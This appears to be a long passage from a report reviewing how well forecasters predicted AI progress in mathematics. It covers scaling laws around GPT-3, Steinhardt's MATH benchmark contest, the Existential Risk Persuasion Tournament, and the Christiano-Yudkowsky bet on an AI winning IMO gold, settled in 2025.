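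Researchers have since tried to predict task scores as reliably as loss, and have had the most success with averages. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted scores on broad collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. In another study they cite, researchers predicted a larger model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power that model needed.

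Scaling laws are less reliable for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Predictions are better when researchers keep conditions fixed. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy under controlled conditions often follows a simple power law in computing power. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. That would have been of limited help with GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it on a different mix of text, only 22% of which came from an expanded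 version of GPT-2's dataset.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one of the more accurate forecasting methods, a neural network that learns from the training histories of publicly available models. It uses a new model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens to predict its later accuracy. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But this method needs a record of the model's accuracy at earlier stages. Before GPT-3, nobody outside OpenAI had one, and for three-digit addition the smaller models' accuracy would have been nearly flat, just above zero. Forecasters in 2026 are much better at predicting how far a visible skill will improve than at predicting a skill that smaller models hardly show.

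### Who believed in scaling before May 2020

The ten people who wrote the January paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. They had written that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better", and OpenAI acted on that view by paying for a model 117 times the size of GPT-2. Gwern cites an estimate that the training cost about $5 million. Spending that much is evidence of sincere belief, but it shows only that OpenAI thought success likely enough to be worth the money. If any of the ten had already seen early results from GPT-3 in January, the paper was not a forecast for them, though it was for its other readers.

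Brown and colleagues don't seem to have regarded the outcome as settled. They wrote that they trained models of eight sizes to test whether the power law would hold, both for loss and for language tasks. They called it "plausible" that learning from examples in the prompt would also improve strongly with size. They published that remark with the results, so it can't be treated as a prediction made beforehand, but it is modest given that they already knew the results.

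The idea was older than OpenAI's paper. In 2017, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, reported smooth improvement with size in translation, speech recognition and other tasks. But a forecaster who relied on it in 2019 could have been too pessimistic about GPT-3. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the Baidu group found that training data had to grow faster than the model, so a model 117 times larger would have needed more than 117 times as much text. Under the rule in OpenAI's January paper, it needed only about 34 times as much.

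Gwern, who was not an early believer in scaling, judged after GPT-3 came out that Google Brain and DeepMind did not share OpenAI's confidence in it. In Gwern's account, DeepMind thought it would have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scaling it up. Gwern inferred this as an outsider from the laboratories' publications and researchers' Twitter posts. If this is roughly right, well-funded experts could look at the same curves as OpenAI and still not think a larger model was worth a few million dollars.

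### Predicting what people would do with it

It was even harder to foresee how useful GPT-3 would be. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so its own developers may not know about an ability until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. Neither the loss nor any test score for the smaller models would have predicted that.

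In January 2020, an attentive reader of the scaling curves could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite accurately, and could reasonably have expected a much larger model to do better on most language tasks. Claims to have foreseen that much are believable. But the curves didn't show that GPT-3 would do three-digit addition, or that people would find so many uses for it, so anyone who claims to have foreseen either needs separate evidence from before May 2020.

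## Forecasting tournaments on machine mathematics in 2021 and 2022

In March 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* introduced MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Each problem has a short final answer, such as 2/3, and a computer checks only whether the model's answer matches it exactly, whereas an IMO problem requires a complete written proof. GPT-3 and similar models solved about 7% of the MATH problems that year. A Berkeley PhD student solved about 75%, and an IMO gold medallist about 90%.

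Nobody had asked forecasters about few-shot learning before GPT-3, partly because it was hard to say in advance what to measure. The MATH benchmark removed that difficulty, because a forecaster only had to name a percentage score and a date.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who had helped to create MATH, started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The other benchmarks were MMLU (the multiple-choice test of specialised knowledge), a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of recognising pictures altered to mislead the model. Participants gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could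 check how far off they were and whether their stated uncertainty had allowed for errors that large.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, put the prize pool at $5,000 per benchmark. This was divided among 60 to 70 people and four dates, with more money for the later dates, so the average reward was only about $20 per person per question.

| Date | Crowd's forecast for MATH in 2021 | Best score reached |
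|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) lists 94.8% as the best score from before 2025. The page also shows a crowd forecast of 95%. The question opened in December 2021, but forecasters could update their predictions until it closed on 1 January 2025, and OpenAI's model o1 had reached about 95% in September 2024.

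The Hypermind forecasts turned out to be far too low, but in August 2021 they seemed, if anything, too high to Steinhardt. He wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He worked out that the crowd's trend implied about 80% by 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but he couldn't see how they had got their numbers.

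### The miss of June 2022

On 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline, Google published Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3% on MATH. The previous record was about 7%. Minerva's score was just short of the crowd's forecast for 2025.

Steinhardt was told that Google's publication date was a coincidence. Had Google published a day later, the crowd's 12.7% forecast would have been about six points too high instead of almost 38 points too low. This is a good reason not to make much of the first-year error by itself. But the crowd's forecast for the following June was only 21%, still far below the result Google had already published.

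The forecasts were closer on the other benchmarks. The best MMLU score was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%, though like the MATH score it fell outside the crowd's 90% interval. The video recognition score was slightly above its forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and the score on the altered pictures was slightly below its forecast (66.6% against 70.4%).

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply been bad at forecasting. They had little money at stake, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he had paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, who used a tool without that limit. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a 25% chance to a score at least that high four years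 later. That is 2 bits of surprise for the score alone, and reaching it in 2022 must have been much more surprising.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, replied that his forecast for MATH was "quite poor". He thought a better interface might have been enough to correct his MMLU forecast, but that Minerva's score on MATH would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

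Another reader argued that forecasters should have been less certain. Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH by then, and scores on a new benchmark can jump once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, then added that this was "posthoc" and that they had made no such prediction. The argument is still sound, because the LAMBADA scores were public in 2021.

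Some forecasters had also relied on descriptions of the problems. One person with a bet on the pace of AI progress downloaded MATH only after Minerva's result, and concluded that the test was easier than its creators and other commentators had suggested. They took the result largely as evidence about the test, and moved their forecast for human-level AI forward by only a few years.

### What experts had expected

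Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He had no forecasts to prove it and relied on his own view from 2021, his impression that he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues, and an anecdote about someone who had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts, on 17 July 2022, for the best MATH and MMLU scores by June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. This was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the Metaculus crowd had done a little better than he had and that the Hypermind forecasters had done worst. Hypermind's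 distribution included the MATH result but missed the MMLU result by a wide margin.

Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had named several likely sources of improvement, including larger models and better use of step-by-step reasoning. He estimated that most of them did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. His ranking of the forecasters is not very secure, because it rests on only two results and he was one of the forecasters he ranked.

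Steinhardt changed his view of experts as a result. The low expectations he was thinking of in 2022 came from "informal hallway conversations". When researchers wrote down numbers and had a small reward for accuracy, their forecasts were fairly accurate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) groups AI experts and superforecasters together in its summary of Steinhardt's experiment, reporting that both systematically underestimated progress and that the results were in the far right tail of their distributions. In Steinhardt's post, the far right tail refers to the Hypermind forecasts for 2022. He described the experts' underestimates that year as anecdotal, and the experts had given no distributions. The summary correctly reports that researchers were better calibrated in the second year.

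### Alexander Wei's 30%

In 2021 Steinhardt had his PhD student Alexander Wei forecast AI's progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought that everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 Wei, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced the company's gold-medal score at the IMO and acknowledged that his forecast had been too low.

He gave this account from memory four years later, when the outcome was known. It is fairly believable because he was admitting an error, as David Levy did with his Go forecast. It also fits the other records. The Hypermind crowd expected 52% for June 2025, which someone who predicted 30% would have found too optimistic, and Steinhardt shared some of that doubt.

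Wei's forecast of 30% on MATH had already failed three years before the olympiad gold medal, so contrasting the two puts the surprise in the wrong year. Minerva passed 30% in June 2022, less than a year after the forecast, and by the end of 2024 the best score was more than three times what Wei had predicted. The forecast was also about short answers to school problems, so it doesn't directly show when he expected an AI to write olympiad proofs.

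### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger group did forecast when an AI would win an olympiad gold medal. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some for the next few years and some for 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether people who made accurate short-term forecasts tended to hold particular views about the long term.

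According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 of the participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) swaps the two numbers, but that must be a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions on AI risk.

The experts typically worked on one of these threats at a university, research laboratory or think tank, so most of them were not AI researchers. One participant had the impression that they qualified by having a respectable publication on a relevant risk. The scoring compares superforecasters with "domain experts", meaning people who answered questions in their own field. For AI, that group was small. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Only nine gave a date for "advanced AI", which the organisers defined by a set of tests, and only five predicted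 when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence existed.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in online groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, to compare forecasts and reasons. Next, they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. Everyone could then submit new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

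Nobody could soon score questions about dates after 2030, so for those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. They also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

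Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the olympiad. The median domain expert expected an AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already bet publicly on whether an AI would win gold by 2025.

### How the forecasts scored

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes. The table adds the surprisal.

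| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |

The gold medal was the biggest surprise of the four for both groups. Three olympiads took place between the end of the tournament and the end of 2025. If forecasters thought AI had the same chance of winning its first gold medal at each one, the superforecasters' overall forecast of 2.3% works out to about 0.8% per olympiad, and the other group's 8.6% to about 3%.

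The figures for the gold medal are less precise than they look. In the XPT's question about advanced AI, participants gave the years by which they thought there was a 5%, 50% and 95% chance. If they answered the olympiad question in the same way, the superforecasters' 2.3% is below the lowest of those probabilities, so it depends on the shape assumed for the curve before the first year. A figure of 4% would have given a surprisal of 4.6 bits. For the three test scores, the probability of the outcome depends on how wide a range of scores counts as a hit, so their surprisals are not strictly comparable with those for the gold medal.

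The olympiad question was among the first to be scored because it asked for a date and AI had won gold by 2025. The questions about more advanced AI also asked for dates, but those dates were still unknown in 2025. The first "when" questions to be scored are therefore biased toward milestones that came quickly. The MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions had fixed deadlines, so they don't have this bias, and forecasters' predictions were too low on those as well.

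### Did the 2025 result count?

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* shortens the question to when AI will "first win an IMO gold medal". Strictly speaking, no AI has won one, because only school students can compete for medals, but the institute counted "gold-level performance".

On that reading, Google DeepMind's result is the safer of the two. The olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs, and the system worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5 hours that contestants have for each session. OpenAI reported working under the same time limits, but it hired three former medallists to grade its proofs. Both systems scored 35 points, so the institute could call the question settled in 2025 without relying on OpenAI's graders.

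The word "win" matters more for interpreting the low probabilities. A participant in 2022 who took it literally might have doubted that the organisers would ever grade a machine, or that a company would enter one. Such doubts would lower the forecast whatever the participant thought of AI's mathematical ability. But they are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the same superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark that doesn't require entering a competition.

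### Why they missed

Each team in the XPT summarized its members' arguments. The summaries that Hadshar collected are about AI in general, so they explain the participants' overall outlook better than they explain any particular forecast. Those who expected slow progress argued that scaling laws might stop holding, in which case AI would need new breakthroughs, and that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Those who expected faster progress pointed to recent results and argued that AI had been advancing faster than forecast. Others answered that this argument gave too much weight to the last few years.

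One participant later wrote that many superforecasters had suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. This person couldn't get them to look closely enough at the reasons for thinking otherwise. Scepticism was a reasonable starting point, because AI had disappointed people before and forecasters had been too optimistic about language models as recently as 2019, when the Metaculus crowd gave an 85% chance to a SuperGLUE score that no model reached in time. The problem was that some participants seem to have remained sceptical even after Minerva was released.

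In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' median 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, so they thought a higher score very unlikely at about the time Minerva reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that many had not heard of Minerva's result or had run out of time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest, in which forecasters had predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, and wrote, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The final forecasts were still too low, although this information was available to anyone who read the team's notes.

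Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Not having seen ChatGPT may explain little about their forecasts, though it is often a fair excuse for others made that autumn. The organisers ran a follow-up survey from November 2022 to February 2023, and many respondents could have tried ChatGPT before answering. The superforecasters' median forecast in the survey was a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. In the tournament they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would declare its existence by 2050. The definitions differ and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, so the figures can't be compared directly, but there is no sign that ChatGPT made the group expect much faster progress.

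The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either method. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The finding doesn't show that extending a straight line would have predicted the gold medal. It is an average over questions on many subjects, including bioweapons and hydrogen prices, and the institute attributes the rules' success partly to rare events that didn't happen and to quantities that change slowly. Neither explanation applies to AI mathematics. On MATH, a straight line through the 6.9% of August 2021 and the 50.3% of June 2022 reaches 100% in the middle of 2023, when the real figure was 69.6%.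 The no-change rule would have given 50.3%. No AI had a record of scores at the olympiad, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

Forecasters have since been more accurate on a harder mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. The result was 40.7%. But this forecast covered only 2025 and was made when the best score had reached 24% or was about to, whereas the XPT's participants had to predict almost three years ahead.

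### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts were also more worried about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Someone could easily take the olympiad result as support for the experts' fears.

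The institute found no support for this in its data. Correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts were also almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

The experts' lead on AI disappears when all fields are combined, partly because experts in other fields, such as climate, were less accurate than the superforecasters. Climate experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Climate experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts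 in both climate and AI expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, but this made only the AI experts more accurate. The AI experts may have known something about language models that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have had the usual enthusiasm of specialists in a field that happened to move quickly. Four outcomes in one field are too few to show which explanation is right.

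## The public bet on an olympiad gold medal, and the markets up to July 2025

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the terms of their bet on an olympiad gold medal in February 2022, four months before the forecasting tournament began. Traders on several prediction markets then followed the question until July 2025.

### What a gold medal takes

IMO contestants attempt three problems in each of two sessions, each worth up to seven points. According to the IMO, about half of them receive medals, with roughly two silvers and three bronzes for every gold, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold cutoff depends on how hard the problems are, and was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In some years four complete solutions, worth 28 points, are enough for gold, and in others a contestant needs five. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest.

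The IMO Grand Challenge, started by AI researchers, was to build an AI that could win gold. To avoid arguments over marking, the proposed rules required the AI to receive and answer each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The AI would get no partial credit, and its makers would have to publish it as open source before the first day of the contest. In September 2020 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Quanta Magazine that if Lean took part that year, "we'd probably get a zero".

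These rules left out systems that read problems and write proofs in ordinary language. In January 2023, a member of the Lean forum recalled that Daniel Selsam, who created the challenge, had thought this so hard that he said he would resign if it happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did it in 2025. The account is second-hand, but it predates those results.

### Looking for something to bet on

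In their 2021 debate about sudden advances in AI, Yudkowsky and Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the IMO in 2008, looked for predictions they disagreed on. Yudkowsky listed some that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it unsatisfying that the bet might pay out only just before the world ended.

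The olympiad came up because Yudkowsky had written that he "would not be surprised at all" if theorem-proving problems started being solved in 2023 and the Grand Challenge was met in 2024. A reader pointed out that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that the challenge would be met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He had doubled the Metaculus figure, and said he would have to look into the matter before going higher. So although the result would not have surprised him, he put the odds at about five to one against it.

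Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he gave it a 4% chance. Then he went through ten recent contests and asked whether a very impressive theorem prover could have won gold at each. He judged four unlikely and four "tough but possible", and could imagine a machine succeeding at the other two. He had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold, and some of the hard problems looked open to brute-force calculation. Based only on this better idea of how hard the contest was, he raised his forecast for gold to 8%. He kept 4% for solving the hardest problem.

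### The terms of February 2022

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a program that had proved some olympiad problems in Lean, two of them from the IMO. OpenAI described it as "still very far from best-student performance". Christiano used the occasion to set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

- **Gold:** Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI built before the contest being able to win gold at the IMO of 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and similar conditions of the Grand Challenge.
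- **Hardest problem:** Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests. This normally meant problem 6. Problem 3 counted instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangements).

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem. Christiano added that a silver or bronze medal wouldn't surprise him. He put the chance of one or the other at perhaps 20%, though he hadn't thought much about that number.

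Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is the difference between the two forecasters' surprisals. Gold carried 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano, who gave it 8%, and 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky, who gave it 16%, a difference of log₂(16/8) = 1. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have raised the stakes, and then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as a flat 16%.

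The unequal stakes made the bet attractive to both. By his own estimate, Christiano had a 92% chance of gaining an eighth of a bit and an 8% chance of losing one bit, for an average gain of about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky's estimate of 16% gave Yudkowsky an average gain of 0.05 bits.

One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Christiano wrote this into the terms but moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that this was far too much to conclude from a question neither man had studied closely. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

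A win for Yudkowsky would therefore show that his forecast was better than Christiano's, but not that he had expected an AI to win gold. Based on their 2022 forecasts, both men should have bet against gold at even odds. Yudkowsky would have earned the same bit if he had forecast 2% and Christiano 1%.

### Who else disagreed, and what the bet could settle

Some readers were more optimistic than either man. One gave gold a 30% chance, calling it "just an intuition". Another thought most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual view. But he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. Neither of them had survey data.

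The comment that best anticipated the result came from a reader who had won an IMO silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics. This reader argued that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. At the 2015 olympiad, for example, the reader thought a dedicated AI might have scored 35 points without coming anywhere near solving problem 6, on combinatorics. In July 2025, both companies' systems scored 35 and failed on problem 6, which was also on combinatorics. But the reader was thinking of programs with special solvers for geometry and certain equations, not general language models.

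Christiano also wrote in advance that, if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He would make smaller changes in the same direction if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems.

He thought a gold medal would provide little evidence about some parts of the original argument. Machine theorem proving had attracted little investment and hardly had a trend to extrapolate, so a jump there would not refute his view that progress is smooth in fields where many people compete.

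### Forecasts before the silver result

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a list of Metaculus medians in which the predicted year was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Most of the change came between July 2021 and July 2022, when OpenAI published its theorem prover and Google published Minerva. The bet was made during the same period, and *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* gave the community's date at the time as December 2032.

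These dates appear to come from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). Forecasters who accounted for the open-source condition should have given a later date than for AI in general, since the leading laboratories rarely publish their best models. One reader of the 2021 debate guessed that most forecasters had not noticed the condition.

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on the bet and would resolve "yes" if either bettor acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Soon after it opened in February 2022, one trader lowered the price from 58% to 40% and remarked that the purchase would mostly tie up funds for years. Both prices were far above the two bettors' forecasts, but such early prices on a play-money site are poor evidence of what anyone seriously believed.

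In 2023 a LessWrong user bet Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute, $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. The bet was recorded before the outcome and used rules similar to those on Metaculus, but without the open-source condition. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the AI companies, said after the outcome, in July 2025, that he too had bet in 2023 and had put the chance of gold by 2027 above 70%. This report has no earlier record of his estimate.

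### One point short in July 2024

On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems. They got 28 points, a silver-medal score, one point below gold. The company had Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who had won two IMO golds, mark the solutions (Google DeepMind, 2024).

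The systems had help that no student gets. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and Willison quotes the company as saying that the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. The answer to problem 6, the number 2, appeared in the formal statement, so some observers suspected that the translators had given it away. Gowers explained that the program had found the answer by itself, by generating several hundred guesses, ruling out most with simple counterexamples and then working on a shortlist.

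This result did not meet the terms of Yudkowsky's bet, which allowed no partial credit. Three days was far over the time limit, and although DeepMind had solved problem 6, the systems did not solve problem 3. The hardest-problem rule selected problem 3 that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. A year later, a member of the Lean forum called the score "morally" gold, on the grounds that any student who solved those four problems would have picked up another point somewhere. Myers disagreed, because markers rarely give partial credit on the hardest problems.

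The market price still rose a lot. Manifold shows a rise of 20 percentage points linked to an early article about the result, since retracted, and another of 30 points linked to the official announcement. A LessWrong commenter reported a price of 69% that evening. If the two rises simply add up, the market was at about 19% before the news, close to Yudkowsky's forecast from 2022.

The same day, the market's title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". A trader who had read the old title as excluding the 2025 contest would have had good reason to price the market lower, so DeepMind may not explain all of the rise.

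### From 85% to about 45%

The price kept rising, and by early 2025 traders on Manifold were citing prices of 81% to 85%. One of them called this a "pretty crazy vibeshift" from a year earlier. Traders disagreed, however, about what would count as a "yes". AdamK argued that it should count if OpenAI's new reasoning model o3-mini reached gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Eric Neyman replied that the AI had to exist before the contest in question. Christiano settled the dispute by saying he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

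The price then fell by about half. A copy of the page saved before the result shows 45%, and a LessWrong commenter later recalled a price of "like 40%" just before the announcement. Christiano's ruling had removed one way of winning. Time was also running out, and the news was mixed. In March 2025, researchers found that leading language models scored below 5% on the proof problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, part of the selection for the American IMO team. Google's Gemini 2.5 soon reached about 25% on the same test. One trader pointed out that AlphaProof had been unable to do combinatorics and had needed days where the contest allowed hours.

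Before the contest, Christiano posted a long statement on Manifold about how he would judge the bet. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been fast, near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought that a traditional theorem prover might win in a year with a low cutoff, but that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems.

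Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. It stood at 65% when it had 36 traders and 52% when it had 216. In spring 2025, a contract on Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* cost 30 cents and would pay a dollar if an AI won. A Manifold trader pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI.

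The lowest price was 12%, on Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, though only nine people had traded and the price is undated. To count, a model had to be publicly available, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest began.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Chance given | Did the July 2025 scores count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, February 2022 | Gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025 | 8% | Yes |
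| Yudkowsky, November 2021 | The same | 16% | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | 45% | Yes |
| Manifold, undated | Gold score at the 2025 contest, within its time limits | 52% | Yes |
| Kalshi, spring 2025 | Gold verified by the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | 30% | Doubtful |
| Manifold, undated | Gold for a model published before the contest | 12% | No |

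The two Manifold markets whose rules best fit the result put the chance of gold at 45% and 52%, which gives surprisals of 1.2 and 0.9 bits. For these markets, the claim in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that prediction market prices implied gold was unlikely is too strong. "Unlikely" fairly describes the 30% and 12% markets, but those required more than a gold-medal score.

### Guesses two weeks before the contest

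People who worked on machine-checked mathematics expected Google to do well. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a Lean forum discussion that began on 28 June, Jiang (2025) guessed that Google's internal model would score above 30 points, and probably closer to 42, while the best general language models, tentatively including Gemini Deep Think, would score between 8 and 21. Google DeepMind scored 35, but with an advanced version of Deep Think, the kind of system Jiang had expected to score lower. Jiang also thought that OpenAI was probably building a model specially for the olympiad, but OpenAI later said that its model was a general one.

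The mathematician Patrick Massot reported that DeepMind's AlphaProof team claimed not to be interested in competing, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would be seen as a failure. Massot added that this could be a bluff. His report is second-hand, but it suggests that some insiders considered a gold medal for DeepMind unremarkable before the contest.

Others on the forum worried more about how anyone would judge the results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complained that AI teams could choose how to translate the problems, work in private and stay silent if they did badly. Myers wanted the contest's own markers to grade proofs written in ordinary language, and the AI itself to choose which attempt to submit. Buzzard was nervous about "possible chaos" in July, partly because people might win or lose a lot of money depending on whether he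 thought the Grand Challenge had been met.

### Which forecasts counted as correct

Christiano had already addressed most of these difficulties in his statement. He would accept proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The AI had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. It had to submit one answer per problem, so a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.

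Yudkowsky's original wording, "technical capability existing by end of 2025", left unclear whether a system built after the July contest would count. Christiano said he would have put the probability at about 10% if AIs could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Letting an AI try any past olympiad would have made success much more likely still.

When OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, the market on the bet jumped to 93%. Two readers disagreed about whether the announcement already met the standard, but the market then resolved "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* called the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. Yudkowsky still won his bit under the written terms. Christiano's 4% forecast held up, but it earned him nothing because Yudkowsky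 had never taken the other side.

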